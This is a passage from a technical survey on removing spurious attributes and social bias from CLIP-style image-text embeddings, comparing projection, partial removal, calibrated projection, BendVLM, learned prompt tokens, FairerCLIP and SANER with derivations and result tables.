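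| General phrase ("a photo of land") | 17.5 | 26.6 |
| Specific phrase ("a photo of forest") | 46.6 | 44.2 |
| Random scene photograph | 42.7 | 48.3 |
| Photograph of the same specific kind of scene | 57.9 | 71.3 |

The general phrase halved worst-group accuracy on the ViT model, while the specific one raised it by 11 points. A user without labelled test images could not tell which phrase to choose. "Land" may be a poor choice because it is part of the word "landbird", so removing its direction also removes some of the class information.

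The random photograph is a useful control because it need not show the same background as the test picture. Removing its direction still raised worst-group accuracy by 7 points on the ViT and 12 on the ResNet, where it did better than the specific phrase. Part of any gain may therefore come from deleting something that scene photographs have in common, so a moderate improvement does not prove that the named background caused the errors. Photographs of the right kind of scene worked best, as one would expect if an attribute's direction in pictures differs from its direction in text. However, they also lowered average accuracy on the ResNet from 92.9% to 81.7%.

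### Removing whole prompts or only their difference

In March 2026, Lian and colleagues offered another explanation for the weak results. Projecting out a whole prompt, they argued, deletes whatever it contains besides the attribute, so they use only differences.

An example with two axes, occupation and gender, shows the problem. Suppose the embeddings, all of length 1, are

male doctor: (0.8, 0.6)
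female doctor: (0.8, −0.6)
doctor: (0.96, 0.28)

"Doctor" is closer to "male doctor" (dot product 0.936) than to "female doctor" (0.600). The two gendered prompts point in different directions, so they span the whole plane, and "doctor" is a weighted sum of them (about 0.83 of the male prompt plus 0.37 of the female one). Projecting out their span therefore leaves (0, 0), which removes the occupation along with the gender.

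The difference between the two prompts is (0, 1.2), which lies entirely on the gender axis. Projecting out this direction changes the "doctor" embedding to (0.96, 0), which still represents the occupation and has the same dot product, 0.768, with both gendered prompts.

Lian and colleagues define a debiased embedding u as fair if it is equally similar to the male prompt p₁ and the female prompt p₂, so u·p₁ = u·p₂. This is equivalent to u·(p₁ − p₂) = 0, so u only has to be perpendicular to the difference between the prompts. Projecting out both prompts forces both similarities to be zero, which is a much stronger condition than equality. Their method therefore returns to working with differences, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did.

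The example exaggerates the harm in classification. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so something always remains, and the attribute prompts that Chuang and colleagues wrote do not name the class. For CelebA they used six, including "A photo of a male." and "A photo of a female celebrity." Projection can still remove much of a class prompt. The blond-hair prompt has a cosine similarity of 0.85 with "female", so removing the "female" direction leaves √(1 − 0.85²), or about 53%, of the prompt's length. Most of what this removes cannot be gender, because the prompt also has a similarity of 0.77 with "male".

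How much this matters depends on the task. In two-class classification, wording shared by both class prompts, such as "a photo of a", cancels out, so losing it does little harm. In image search, the system has to find the right picture among thousands from a single query, so any part of the query may matter.

### Removing only part of the attribute

Lian and colleagues also argue against deleting the attribute component completely. They keep some of it, and derive a formula for how much.

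Take an embedding e of length 1. Let p be the length of its component inside the attribute subspace and q the length of the rest, so that p² + q² = 1. The debiased embedding u also has length 1 and keeps both parts of e, but in new proportions, with an attribute component of length α. Two quantities then compete:

attribute leakage: L(α) = α
fidelity loss: V(α) = 1 − cos(u, e) = 1 − αp − q√(1 − α²)

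Setting α = p leaves the embedding unchanged, with no fidelity loss. Setting α = 0 gives full projection, with no leakage and a fidelity loss of 1 − q. Between these extremes, less leakage always means more fidelity loss. Every α from 0 to p, including full projection, is Pareto-optimal, meaning that neither quantity can improve without the other getting worse. Lian and colleagues describe their solution as Pareto-optimal, but choosing a particular α requires a further rule.

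Their rule divides each quantity by its largest value in this range and chooses the α at which the two results are equal:

α/p = V(α) / (1 − q)

The solution is

α* = (E − q√(E² − p²)) / (E² + q²), with E = p + (1 − q)/p

For "doctor" in the example, p = 0.28 and q = 0.96, which gives α* ≈ 0.108. The new embedding is about (0.994, 0.108). Its similarity is 0.86 to "male doctor" and 0.73 to "female doctor". It is still closer to "male doctor", but the gap has shrunk from 0.34 to 0.13.

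For any embedding, the rule keeps between 38% and 50% of the attribute component, even when the attribute causes most of the errors. When p is small, the equation for the share kept, s = α/p, reduces to s = (1 − s)², so s is about 0.38. As p approaches 1, s rises to 0.5. Lian and colleagues defend a fixed compromise by arguing that the method has no task data to guide a better choice, but someone who wants the attribute gone may still find 38% too much.

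They also prove a limit on how far the similarity between an image and a text can move when the method changes both:

|u_I·u_T − e_I·e_T| ≤ √(2V_I) + √(2V_T)

Here V_I and V_T are the fidelity losses of the image and the text. If both embeddings had the same proportions as "doctor", the limit would be 0.35 with partial removal and 0.57 with full projection. The limit for partial removal is lower, but a change of 0.35 is still as large as the original difference between the male and female similarities in the example. Lian and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee covers the geometry of the embeddings, not accuracy on a task.

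The classification tests used CelebA, with groups defined by gender and age together, and FACET, where the task is to recognise 18 occupations and the groups are defined by gender. F1 combines the share of a class's members that the model finds with the share of its predictions for that class that are correct. The accuracy gap is the largest difference in accuracy between groups, averaged over classes. The image search tests used captions from COCO and Flickr30K, with words such as "woman" replaced by "person". Recall is the share of captions whose own picture appears in the top five results, and skew measures how far the groups' shares of the results differ from their shares of the collection. All values are for ViT-L/14, multiplied by 100.

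| Measure | Unmodified | Whole prompts projected out | Partial removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, F1 | 54.0 | 49.3 | 56.5 |
| CelebA, accuracy gap | 25.1 | 26.0 | 23.6 |
| FACET, F1 | 70.8 | 68.6 | 70.7 |
| FACET, accuracy gap | 8.9 | 9.0 | 8.3 |
| COCO, recall | 83.8 | 74.5 | 81.1 |
| COCO, skew | 13.4 | 13.6 | 10.1 |
| Flickr30K, recall | 91.0 | 84.4 | 90.4 |
| Flickr30K, skew | 20.3 | 14.1 | 11.8 |

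Projecting out whole prompts reduced F1 and recall in every case and made the results clearly fairer only on Flickr30K. The largest losses were in image search, as expected from the argument about shared wording. Partial removal reduced performance far less. With ResNet-50, it lowered F1 from 60.7 to 58.5 on CelebA and from 59.2 to 58.6 on FACET, where projecting out whole prompts lowered F1 to 47.8.

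Partial removal improved fairness only modestly, narrowing the accuracy gaps by 1.5 points on CelebA and 0.6 on FACET. Some rival methods matched or slightly beat it on fairness but lost more F1 or recall. The COCO skew is also not very sensitive to ranking, because it covers the top 1,000 results, which include most of the 1,368 image-text pairs however they are ranked.

The comparison also changes three things at once. The new method uses differences between prompts instead of projecting out whole prompts, removes the component partly instead of completely, and changes images as well as text. When Lian and colleagues applied their method to the text alone, the skew on Flickr30K was 13.3, compared with 14.1 for the older method and 11.8 for the full version. Much of the fairness advantage therefore came from changing the images too. Because partial removal is not an orthogonal projection,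 applying it to the images as well as the text reduces the attribute's contribution further.

The ablations do not include a version of the method that uses differences but deletes them completely, so it is unclear how much of the preserved F1 and recall comes from a better subspace and how much from leaving over a third of the attribute in place.

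## Calibrating with prompt pairs that differ only in the spurious attribute

Projection works unevenly partly because a small set of prompts describes an attribute poorly. "This is a water background." and seven similar sentences do not cover every way water can enter the embedding of "waterbird", and they also carry content unrelated to water. Chuang and colleagues therefore added counterfactual prompt pairs that name the same class and differ only in the spurious attribute, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor". A projection that removes gender should map both prompts to nearly the same point, and calibration adjusts the projection until it does.

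A pair of prompts shows how the embedding of a class prompt moves when the gender it mentions changes. An attribute prompt such as "a photo of a male" lacks this information because it only gives a position in the embedding space.

For CelebA, two pairs were enough, one for each hair colour. For Waterbirds, Chuang and colleagues wrote five sentences per bird, with endings such as "with land background", "in the forest" and "in the ocean", and paired them in every combination, giving ten pairs per bird. Four of these pairs do not contrast land with water, for example "in the ocean" with "in the water", so the calibration also removes differences between kinds of water. Molahasani and colleagues have a language model write the scene descriptions, and other methods learn prompts by gradient descent.

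### The calibration objective and its solution

Let S be the set of pairs, with |S| members, and let zᵢ and zⱼ be the embeddings of the two prompts in a pair. P₀ is the projection that deletes the span of the attribute prompts. The calibrated matrix P minimises

‖P − P₀‖² + (λ/|S|) Σ ‖Pzᵢ − Pzⱼ‖²

where the sum runs over all pairs and the squared norm of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries. The first term keeps P close to P₀. The second is the average squared distance that remains between the members of a pair, multiplied by a weight λ. With λ = 0, the solution is P₀ itself.

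To find the minimum, write D for the sum of (zᵢ − zⱼ)(zᵢ − zⱼ)ᵀ over all pairs and set the derivative with respect to P to zero:

2(P − P₀) + (2λ/|S|) PD = 0

Collecting the terms with P gives P(I + (λ/|S|)D) = P₀, and multiplying by the inverse from the right gives

P* = P₀ (I + (λ/|S|) Σ (zᵢ − zⱼ)(zᵢ − zⱼ)ᵀ)⁻¹

The inverse always exists because D has no negative eigenvalues, so every eigenvalue of the matrix in brackets is at least 1. The objective is convex, so this solution minimizes it.

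An embedding first passes through the inverse, which Chuang and colleagues call the calibration matrix, and then through P₀. The singular value decomposition of the pair differences shows what the calibration matrix does. If uₖ is one of the perpendicular directions it finds and σₖ the corresponding singular value, the matrix multiplies an embedding's component along uₖ by

1 / (1 + λσₖ²/|S|)

Calibration shrinks embeddings along the directions in which the prompt pairs differ, most strongly where the differences are large and consistent. It leaves any component perpendicular to all the differences unchanged.

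In the earlier example with an occupation axis and a gender axis, the difference between "male doctor" and "female doctor" was (0, 1.2). With this single pair, the factor for the gender axis is 1/(1 + 1.44λ), which is 0.41 at λ = 1 and about 0.0007 at λ = 1000.

The graded shrinkage should separate the attribute from noise, since noise varies between pairs. But Chuang and colleagues set λ to 1000 for their classifiers, which leaves little of the grading. Suppose two pair differences each have length 0.5 and a cosine similarity of 0.9. The squared singular values are 0.475 for the direction they share and 0.025 for the direction in which they diverge. With λ = 1000, calibration multiplies the components along these directions by about 0.004 and 0.07, so it removes 93% of the component even where the pairs diverge. It then works much like a projection that deletes every pair difference.

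### The equalisation loss

The same matrix solves a second problem. If the embedding of the plain "doctor" prompt is fair, it is no closer to the male version of the prompt than to the female one. Starting from the original embedding z₀, one can look for a nearby z that comes close to this by minimising

‖z − z₀‖² + (λ/|S|) Σ (z·zᵢ − z·zⱼ)²

The solution is the calibration matrix times z₀. In the example, "doctor" was (0.96, 0.28) and was more similar to the male prompt than to the female one by 0.336. At λ = 1 the embedding becomes (0.96, 0.115) and the difference falls to 0.138; at λ = 1000 it is about 0.0002. Bolukbasi and colleagues used a similar equalising step for word embeddings, but theirs moved the paired words, while minimising this loss moves the prompt that the classifier will use.

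Chuang and colleagues describe the two losses as having the same solution, but this is exact only without P₀. Take an embedding (1, 0.5), where the first axis is the class and the second is gender, and let the pairs differ only along the second axis. With a very large λ, the calibration matrix turns the embedding into (1, 0), which is equally similar to both members of every pair. Now suppose the attribute prompt also contains some class content and points along (0.6, 0.8). Projecting it out gives

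(1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48)

The gender component returns with the opposite sign. The members of each pair still map to the same point, so the calibration loss is as low as before, but the gender shown in a picture affects its score again. Using only two dimensions exaggerates this effect. Adding P₀ helped in the classification tests. Chuang and colleagues leave P₀ out for the image generator Stable Diffusion because they want to balance the genders in its images rather than erase gender.

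### Results for classification

The table gives worst-group accuracy first and average accuracy second, in per cent, as Chuang and colleagues report them.

| Encoder and test set | Unmodified | Projection | Calibrated projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 39.6 / 77.3 | 48.1 / 83.6 | 74.0 / 78.7 |
| ResNet-50, CelebA | 75.9 / 82.3 | 61.4 / 86.4 | 82.2 / 84.4 |
| ViT-L/14, Waterbirds | 45.3 / 84.4 | 61.4 / 86.4 (doubtful) | 68.8 / 84.5 |
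| ViT-L/14, CelebA | 72.8 / 87.6 | 71.1 / 87.0 | 76.1 / 86.2 |

Calibration improved worst-group accuracy over the unmodified model in all four cases, by 3.3 to 34.4 points. The smallest gain, on CelebA, amounts to only about six pictures if the worst group there is the 180 blond men.

Chuang and colleagues also compared calibration, which uses no pictures, with small adapter networks that Zhang and Ré had trained on labelled pictures. The adapters had higher worst-group accuracy in every case, with 83.7% and 90.0% for ResNet-50 and 86.9% and 84.6% for ViT-L/14. Calibration had the smaller gap between average and worst-group accuracy only for ResNet-50 on Waterbirds (4.7 points against 5.7), where its average accuracy was 10.7 points lower than the adapters'.

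An ablation with ResNet-50 tests calibration and projection separately. On CelebA, calibration without the projection P₀ reached 81.6% worst-group accuracy, almost as high as the full method. On Waterbirds, calibration alone reached 55.6% and projection alone 48.1%, but together they reached 74.0%. This fits the paper's explanation that gender is easier to put into words than a background. The word lists may also matter, because the attribute prompts for Waterbirds include mountains, beaches and ports, which none of the pairs mention.

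The choice of λ made little difference. Raising it from 200 to 1000 increased worst-group accuracy from 71.8% to 74.0% on Waterbirds and from 80.7% to 82.2% on CelebA, which is reassuring for users who have no labelled images to tune λ. However, average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 80.8% to 78.7%. Whether the prompt pairs name the class matters far more than the value of λ.

When Lian and colleagues tested calibration with ViT-L/14 in 2026, it hardly differed from plain projection. On CelebA, F1 was 50.1, compared with 49.3 for projection and 54.0 for the unmodified model. The average accuracy gap between groups was 26.1 points, slightly worse than the unmodified model's 25.1. On FACET, F1 fell from 70.8 to 69.3 and the gap grew from 8.9 to 9.2 points. These tests use different groups and measures, so they don't directly contradict the earlier results. But the strongest earlier results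 came from ResNet-50, and the earlier gain on CelebA with ViT-L/14 was also small.

### Results for image search

For search on FairFace, Chuang and colleagues measured the skew of the top 1,000 results, where zero means an even mix.

| Encoder | Method | Gender | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | Unmodified | 0.206 | 0.743 | 0.797 |
| ViT-B/32 | Projection | 0.146 | 0.755 | 0.635 |
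| ViT-B/32 | Calibrated projection | 0.102 | 0.638 | 0.641 |
| ViT-L/14 | Unmodified | 0.206 | 0.768 | 0.703 |
| ViT-L/14 | Projection | 0.349 | 0.605 | 0.706 |
| ViT-L/14 | Calibrated projection | 0.200 | 0.461 | 0.662 |

The largest improvement is for race with ViT-L/14, where skew fell from 0.768 to 0.461. FairFace has seven race categories, so these values mean that the most over-represented one makes up about 31% and 23% of the results, respectively. For gender, calibration halved the skew with the smaller encoder. With ViT-L/14, it reversed the increase caused by projection, but the final skew of 0.200 was only slightly below the original 0.206.

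In tests by Lian and colleagues, calibration lowered recall in the top five results from 83.8% to 75.2% on COCO and from 91.0% to 85.3% on Flickr30K. It reduced skew from 20.3 to 14.3 on Flickr30K but did not reduce it on COCO.

### BendVLM and class-conditional fairness

Calibration makes a query equally similar to two pieces of text. A search engine compares the query with pictures, and equality in text does not guarantee equality there. Gerych and colleagues built BendVLM around a criterion that refers to pictures. They call a text embedding z class-conditionally fair for class c if its expected distance to pictures of that class is the same for every attribute value:

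E[d(x, z) | a₁, c] = E[d(x, z) | a₂, c]

Here x is an image embedding, d is cosine distance, and a₁ and a₂ are two values of the attribute. For the query "a photo of a nurse", the criterion requires pictures of male and female nurses to be equally close to the query on average. It does not require this for pictures of men and women in general.

The paper proves that making a query perpendicular to the attribute direction does not ensure that the query is equally similar to images of both groups. For example, suppose the first axis is occupation, the second is gender, and projection has turned the query "doctor" into (1, 0). Pictures of male doctors average (0.8, 0.6) and pictures of female doctors average (0.6, −0.8), perhaps because more of the men wear white coats. The query has no gender component, but its similarity is 0.8 to the average for men and 0.6 to the average for women, so the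 pictures of men rank higher.

BendVLM therefore works in two steps. In the first, it projects out the query's own attribute subspace, using versions of the query that a language model with 7 billion parameters writes for each attribute value. In the second step, it uses a reference collection of pictures with attribute labels. The collection needs no class labels, because for each attribute value BendVLM takes the 100 pictures closest to the query and treats them as examples of the class. It averages each set to get μ₁ and μ₂, and then finds the embedding closest to the current query z′ that is equally similar to both averages. The closed-form solution in the paper simplifies to

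z* ∝ z′ − ((δ·z′) / ‖δ‖²) δ, with δ = μ₁ − μ₂

This is another orthogonal projection, along a direction that is computed from pictures and changes with the query. In the example, δ = (0.2, 1.4), and the new query is about (0.99, −0.14) after rescaling. Its similarity to both averages is 0.71. To be equally similar to both, the query has to lean slightly toward "female", which plain projection or text-based calibration would not allow. The formula covers attributes with two values, and a numerical solver finds the embedding when there are more.

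Gerych and colleagues tested search on three collections of faces. They used half of each collection for reference and searched the other half, with queries built from words such as "delinquent" and "terrorist". The table gives the gender skew of the top 500 results relative to the collection's gender mix.

| Collection and encoder | Unmodified | Projection | Calibrated projection | BendVLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
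| UTKFace, ViT-B/16 | 0.308 | 0.384 | 0.447 | 0.097 |
| UTKFace, ViT-L/14 | 0.166 | 0.200 | 0.166 | 0.067 |
| FairFace, ViT-B/16 | 0.338 | 0.520 | 0.606 | 0.080 |
| FairFace, ViT-L/14 | 0.300 | 0.155 | 0.166 | 0.086 |
| CelebA, ViT-B/16 | 0.749 | 0.284 | 0.296 | 0.139 |
| CelebA, ViT-L/14 | 0.702 | 0.291 | 0.223 | 0.217 |

BendVLM had the lowest skew in every row, though only narrowly on CelebA with ViT-L/14. Calibration had inconsistent effects, and on FairFace with ViT-B/16 it nearly doubled the skew, to a level at which roughly nine in ten results show the same gender. That test used the same attribute, collection and method as Chuang and colleagues' search test, but a different encoder and different queries. Users therefore cannot assume that text-only calibration will help with a new encoder.

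For queries about hair colour on CelebA, BendVLM was fairer than calibration and about as accurate. The paper measures accuracy as the chance that a picture of the right class scores higher than a picture of another class, in the group where this chance is lowest. With ViT-L/14, accuracy was 76.1% for the unmodified model, 80.3% with calibration and 80.2% with BendVLM. Gender skew was 0.307, 0.260 and 0.132, respectively.

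The improvement in fairness comes from the reference pictures, not from the query-specific text directions. With ViT-L/14, the first step alone left the skew at 0.308, no better than the unmodified model and slightly worse than projection with one global subspace (0.295). The second step alone reduced it to 0.204 but did not improve accuracy. Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, reran BendVLM on CelebA with ViT-B/16 and got a similar skew to the original paper, 0.180 against 0.191. A variant that appears to consist of the first step alone had a skew of 0.292, almost the same as the unmodified model's 0.294. When they also projected the image embeddings along a gender direction learned from labelled images, the skew fell further, to 0.115. Gerych, Parent and colleagues (2026), in *Wring Out the Bias*, likewise found that directions from pictures reduced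 bias more than directions from text.

BendVLM can also increase bias. With FLAVA, another image-text model, it raised the skew for hair-colour queries from 0.164 to 0.213, although calibration raised it much more, to 0.542. Removing gender also increased racial imbalance on FairFace, where two measures of it rose by about 45% after calibration and by 25% and 38% after BendVLM. BendVLM's second step alone left both measures roughly unchanged, so the increase comes from projecting out text directions. *Wring Out the Bias* attributes this to other associations making up a larger share of the embedding once the gender component is gone. It proposes rotating the embedding within the gender subspace instead of deleting that subspace, and using this rotation in BendVLM changed the other biases less.

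For classification, *SegDebias* (Wu and Cai, 2025) reports that BendVLM with ViT-L/14 has a worst-group accuracy of 64.3% on Waterbirds and 70.9% on CelebA. Both are lower than the calibrated projection's accuracies, and the CelebA figure is also lower than the unmodified model's 72.8%. The paper's figures for the other text-based methods exactly match those of Chuang and colleagues, so the comparison probably mixes two set-ups. But BendVLM's criterion also gives a reason to expect weak results. It makes blond men and blond women equally close to the "blond" prompt, but it doesn't limit how close blond men are to the "dark hair" prompt, and the classifier's answer depends on both distances.

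The main drawback is that the user must have pictures labelled by the attribute and cannot just name it. These pictures can come from a different collection than the one being searched. When FairFace supplied the reference pictures for CelebA, BendVLM still had a lower skew than calibration with both encoders. Gerych and colleagues suggest that CLIP could supply the labels, which would save work but would carry CLIP's errors about gender into the correction.

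Some queries need no correction. BendVLM assumes that a filter sets aside queries that mention the attribute on purpose, such as "a picture of a male nurse". *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* (2026) extends this to queries whose meaning has little to do with demographic attributes. It argues that a uniform correction is either too weak for the sensitive queries or strong enough to distort the others. Its method uses reinforcement learning at test time to correct selectively, and it reports less bias and higher ImageNet accuracy than methods that treat all queries alike.

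### What else differs within a pair

Calibration treats everything that differs within a pair as spurious. "Male nurse" and "female nurse" differ in a single word, but their embeddings depend on the captions and pictures those words appeared with. People often write "male nurse" in a caption because the nurse's gender is unusual, so the phrase may also suggest "unusual nurse". "Female nurse" adds less to "nurse". In the prompt embeddings used for an image-generation experiment in *Bias Begets Bias* (Kuchlous, Li and Wang, 2024), "nurse" was closer to its female version and "philosopher" to its male one, while "person" was about equally close to both.

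Race shows the same asymmetry. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) compared "a photo of a person" with prompts that also name the person's race. For pictures of white people, CLIP scored the neutral prompt higher in 51%, 54% and 33% of cases in three collections. For pictures of Black and Asian people, it usually gave the higher score to the prompt that names their race. A pair such as "white doctor" and "Black doctor" therefore differs both in race and in how normal it is to mention race.

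Some of the extra content is much further from the attribute. *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024) generated images to match a prompt according to CLIP. For "A successful female student in university", some of the images showed partial nudity, which the prompt doesn't mention. If the word "female" adds sexualised content to an embedding, making the embeddings of the two prompts in a pair equal also removes that content. This is desirable in a search for students, because the association is part of the bias.

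The extra content harms classification when it overlaps with the class. "A landbird in the ocean" suggests that the bird is in the water, while "a landbird with water background" only describes the scenery. Being in the water is evidence for a waterbird, so removing the difference between "in the ocean" and "in the forest" through calibration may also remove some class information. With ResNet-50, adding calibration to projection lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds from 83.6% to 78.7%. This fits the explanation, but a change in how often the classifier predicts "waterbird" could have the same effect.

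Using several wordings for each attribute value reduces the problem somewhat. Lian and colleagues compared versions of their method on Flickr30K, where the unmodified model had a gender skew of 20.3. The skew fell to 13.4 with a single wording for each gender, 14.1 with only the paraphrases, and 11.8 with both. A single wording gave most of the improvement, so for gender in image search, a simple pair seems to be a usable, if impure, description of the attribute.

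## Learning prompts and adapters from a named attribute

Calibration computes its correction with a formula and, as Chuang and colleagues point out, needs no additional training or data. Other methods keep CLIP's encoders frozen and train something small around them, such as a few prompt tokens, the last linear layers or an extra network. Training can correct associations that a handful of prompt pairs would miss, but what the method removes then depends on both the training examples and the words that name the attribute.

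### Two learned tokens and an adversary

Berg, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away*, placed two learned tokens before every text query. A text encoder normally starts by converting each token, a word or part of a word, into a vector, but they learned these two vectors directly.

They trained the tokens on FairFace pictures with gender labels and ten queries such as "a photo of a smart person". For each picture, CLIP computes the similarity to all ten queries. A small network, the adversary, receives only these ten scores and predicts the person's gender. If it predicts better than chance, the scores depend on gender. The adversary learns to minimise its prediction loss L_adv, while the tokens learn to minimise

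−L_adv + λ L_match

The first term trains the tokens to make the adversary fail. L_match, weighted by λ = 0.05, is CLIP's contrastive loss on captioned photographs from Flickr30K. Without it, the tokens could make the adversary fail by giving every picture the same scores. The adversary trains alone for two epochs, and then training alternates between the tokens and the adversary every ten batches. A run takes about three hours on one GPU.

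The method specifies gender through image labels, without using the word "gender". It uses text only to specify the queries that should not depend on gender.

The table shows gender skew in the top 1,000 results on FairFace and recall in the top five results on Flickr30K, in per cent.

| Version | Gender skew | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified CLIP | 0.233 | 85.9 |
| Two untrained tokens | – | 70.1 |
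| Tokens trained with the adversary only | 0.073 | 64.2 |
| Tokens trained with the matching loss only | 0.247 | 90.6 |
| Tokens trained with both | 0.113 | 88.5 |

The full method reduced the share of results showing one gender from roughly 63% to 56%. Inserting the tokens caused most of the recall loss seen with the adversary alone, since even untrained tokens lowered recall by 16 points. The gain in recall with both losses is misleading because the matching loss used training data from the same collection as the test captions. Adding the adversary to the matching loss lowered recall by 2 points. When Lian and colleagues tested the method with ViT-L/14, recall fell from 91.0% to 87.2% on Flickr30K and from 83.8% to 77.2% on COCO.

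With the adversary alone, fine-tuning layers of the text encoder instead of the tokens made the bias much worse. The skew rose to 0.691, close to the two-gender maximum of log 2, or about 0.693, so nearly all results showed one gender. This is probably because L_adv is largest when the adversary is confidently wrong, not when it is unsure. A model with enough trainable parameters can make the adversary confidently wrong by reversing the association between a query and a gender. Two tokens probably have too little influence to do this.

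The tokens also work best on the kind of query used to train them. *SANER* tested them on FairFace with adjectives, occupations and activities. Skew fell from 0.229 to 0.123 for adjectives but only from 0.337 to 0.299 for occupations, and it rose slightly for activities, from 0.195 to 0.200.

### Putting the attribute into the fine-tuning loss

For classification, Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, trained only the projection layers, which map the encoders' outputs into the joint space. They added four terms to CLIP's contrastive loss, all of the same form. For an embedding aᵢ, a member aₚ of the same set and members a_q of other sets, the term is

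−log [ exp(aᵢ·aₚ/τ) / (Σₚ exp(aᵢ·aₚ/τ) + Σ_q exp(aᵢ·a_q/τ)) ]

where τ is a learned temperature. Minimising it pulls members of a set together and pushes the sets apart. Two of the terms sort pictures and prompts by class. The other two take the spurious attribute into account, so that waterbirds on water move away from waterbirds on land as well as from landbirds. The attribute term for pictures needs an attribute label on each one, but the term for prompts needs only words.

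To find attributes worth naming, Yang and colleagues searched the training pictures with a detector that accepts arbitrary object names. They ranked the detected objects by how much CLIP's accuracy fell when each was absent, and a person then decided which ones were spurious. For baby pacifiers in ImageNet, accuracy was more than 60 points lower in pictures without a baby.

The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in per cent.

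| Training | ResNet-50 | ViT-L/14, larger input pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 | 34.0 |
| Standard classification loss | 54.4 | 58.1 |
| CLIP's contrastive loss | 77.1 | 89.7 |
| With the attribute term for prompts | 77.5 | 89.7 |
| With the attribute term for pictures | 77.5 | 90.5 |

Fine-tuning with CLIP's own loss, which includes no mention of the background, achieved almost all of the 23- and 32-point gains over the standard classification loss that Yang and colleagues emphasise. Average accuracy with ResNet-50 rose from 81.3% to 84.7% with the term for prompts, but this gain could come from the class terms alone, because every version in their ablation includes at least one attribute term.

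They argue that their method also makes the model focus on the bird. They compare the heat maps for the correct and incorrect classes and calculate the correct map's share of the overlap with the bird. For landbirds on water, the share was 0.128 after ordinary contrastive fine-tuning and 0.499 with the attribute term for prompts. But the ordinary model scored 0.885 for waterbirds on water. Its "waterbird" map covered the bird in both cases, so the low score for landbirds does not prove that the model was using the background.

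The method failed for can openers, which CLIP recognises partly by the can. Adding the language term to prompt learning lowered worst-group accuracy from 75% to 68%. Yang and colleagues blame the variety of can openers, the small number of examples and the metal parts that openers share with cans. They also warn that the term works only if CLIP already connects the attribute's name with its appearance, which is less likely for rare or specialised attributes.

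### Replacing labels with CLIP's guesses or edited captions

Attribute names can also stand in for labels. *FairerCLIP* uses CLIP itself to guess each training picture's class and attribute from text prompts, and then learns new image and text embeddings from these guesses. It measures how strongly an embedding Z depends on an attribute S by

Dep(Z, S) = Σⱼ Σ_β Cov²(Zⱼ, β(S))

where Zⱼ is one coordinate of the embedding and β runs over a basis of functions of the attribute. With Y for the class, and Z_I and Z_T for the image and text embeddings, the method maximises

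Dep(Z_I, Y) − τ_I Dep(Z_I, S) + Dep(Z_T, Y) − τ_T Dep(Z_T, S) + τ_z Dep(Z_I, Z_T)

These terms preserve the class, reduce the attribute and keep pictures aligned with text. The weights τ set the balance.

Each new coordinate is a weighted sum of kernel functions, which measure how similar an input is to each training example. This makes the mapping nonlinear but keeps the weights easy to compute. If one of the two mappings is fixed, the best weights for the other follow from the leading eigenvectors of a problem built around the matrix

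H(K_Y − τK_S + τ_z Z_O Z_Oᵀ)H

K_Y and K_S record which training examples share a class or an attribute value. Z_O contains the embeddings from the fixed mapping, and H subtracts averages. The method alternates between the two mappings and updates its class guesses after each round, but it keeps the original attribute guesses because later embeddings contain less information about the attribute. The method took 32 seconds on Waterbirds, compared with 1,202 for the adapters of Zhang and Ré.

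The paper states that a dependence of zero means the embedding is independent of the attribute. This is too strong for an attribute with two values. Every function of such an attribute is a constant plus a multiple of a yes/no indicator, so the measure only compares the two groups' average embeddings. If the groups have the same average but one is more spread out, the dependence is zero, although a nonlinear classifier could still partly tell them apart.

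The table compares worst-group accuracy in per cent. Both versions of *FairerCLIP* use guessed attributes in training, but their settings were chosen on validation data with true attribute labels.

| Encoder and test set | Calibrated projection | *FairerCLIP*, guessed classes | *FairerCLIP*, true classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 74.0 | 74.8 | 75.4 |
| ResNet-50, CelebA | 82.2 | 80.4 | 81.5 |
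| ViT-L/14, Waterbirds | 68.8 | 78.1 | 86.0 |
| ViT-L/14, CelebA | 76.1 | 86.1 | 85.2 |

With ViT-L/14, training on guesses beat calibration by about 10 points on both datasets, but with ResNet-50 it made little difference. In an ablation on CelebA, dropping the terms that remove the attribute lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.1% to 75.0%, close to the unmodified model's 72.8%. Updating the class guesses contributed 5 points of worst-group accuracy.

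The results depend on having training images similar to the test images. Lian and colleagues report that the method relied on face datasets such as FairFace. On FACET, which shows whole people in varied scenes, the accuracy gap between genders was 9.2 points, slightly larger than the unmodified model's 8.9.

*SANER* learns from ordinary captions instead of face collections. It changes "A woman is eating salad" to the neutral "A person is eating salad" and also creates "woman" and "man" versions. A small network r adds a correction to the neutral caption's embedding z, giving h = z + r(z). The main loss measures how much h's similarity to the gendered versions varies, and is zero when h is equally similar to both.

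The first loss in *SANER* has the same aim as the equalisation loss of Chuang and colleagues, but *SANER* also trains the network to leave explicit mentions of gender intact. It does this with a second loss that compares the embeddings of the original captions, many of which contain words such as "woman", before and after correction. The third loss is CLIP's contrastive loss, with a very small weight. *SANER* trains the network on 170,624 COCO image-caption pairs whose captions mention people, without any attribute labels.

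The table shows gender skew on FairFace with a mid-sized CLIP model.

| Query type | Unmodified | Projection | *SANER* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | 0.229 | 0.154 | 0.089 |
| Occupations | 0.337 | 0.374 | 0.145 |
| Activities | 0.195 | 0.150 | 0.077 |

The improvement extends to all three query types, probably because COCO captions describe many different situations. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 65.4% to 65.2%, while the tokens of Berg and colleagues reduced it to 64.1%. The improvement was smaller for age, where skew for adjectives fell from 1.111 to 0.960. The method suits attributes that captions express in a few replaceable words. A word list for "water background" would be harder to write, because ponds, waves, boats and swimming can all imply water.

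### Test-time methods that need no attribute name

Two recent methods do without the attribute's name. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, select a prompt instead of learning one. They start with 80 ready-made templates, such as "a sketch of a [class name]", and give each template a separation score for the picture v:

σ = max_c cos(v, u_c) − min_c cos(v, u_c)

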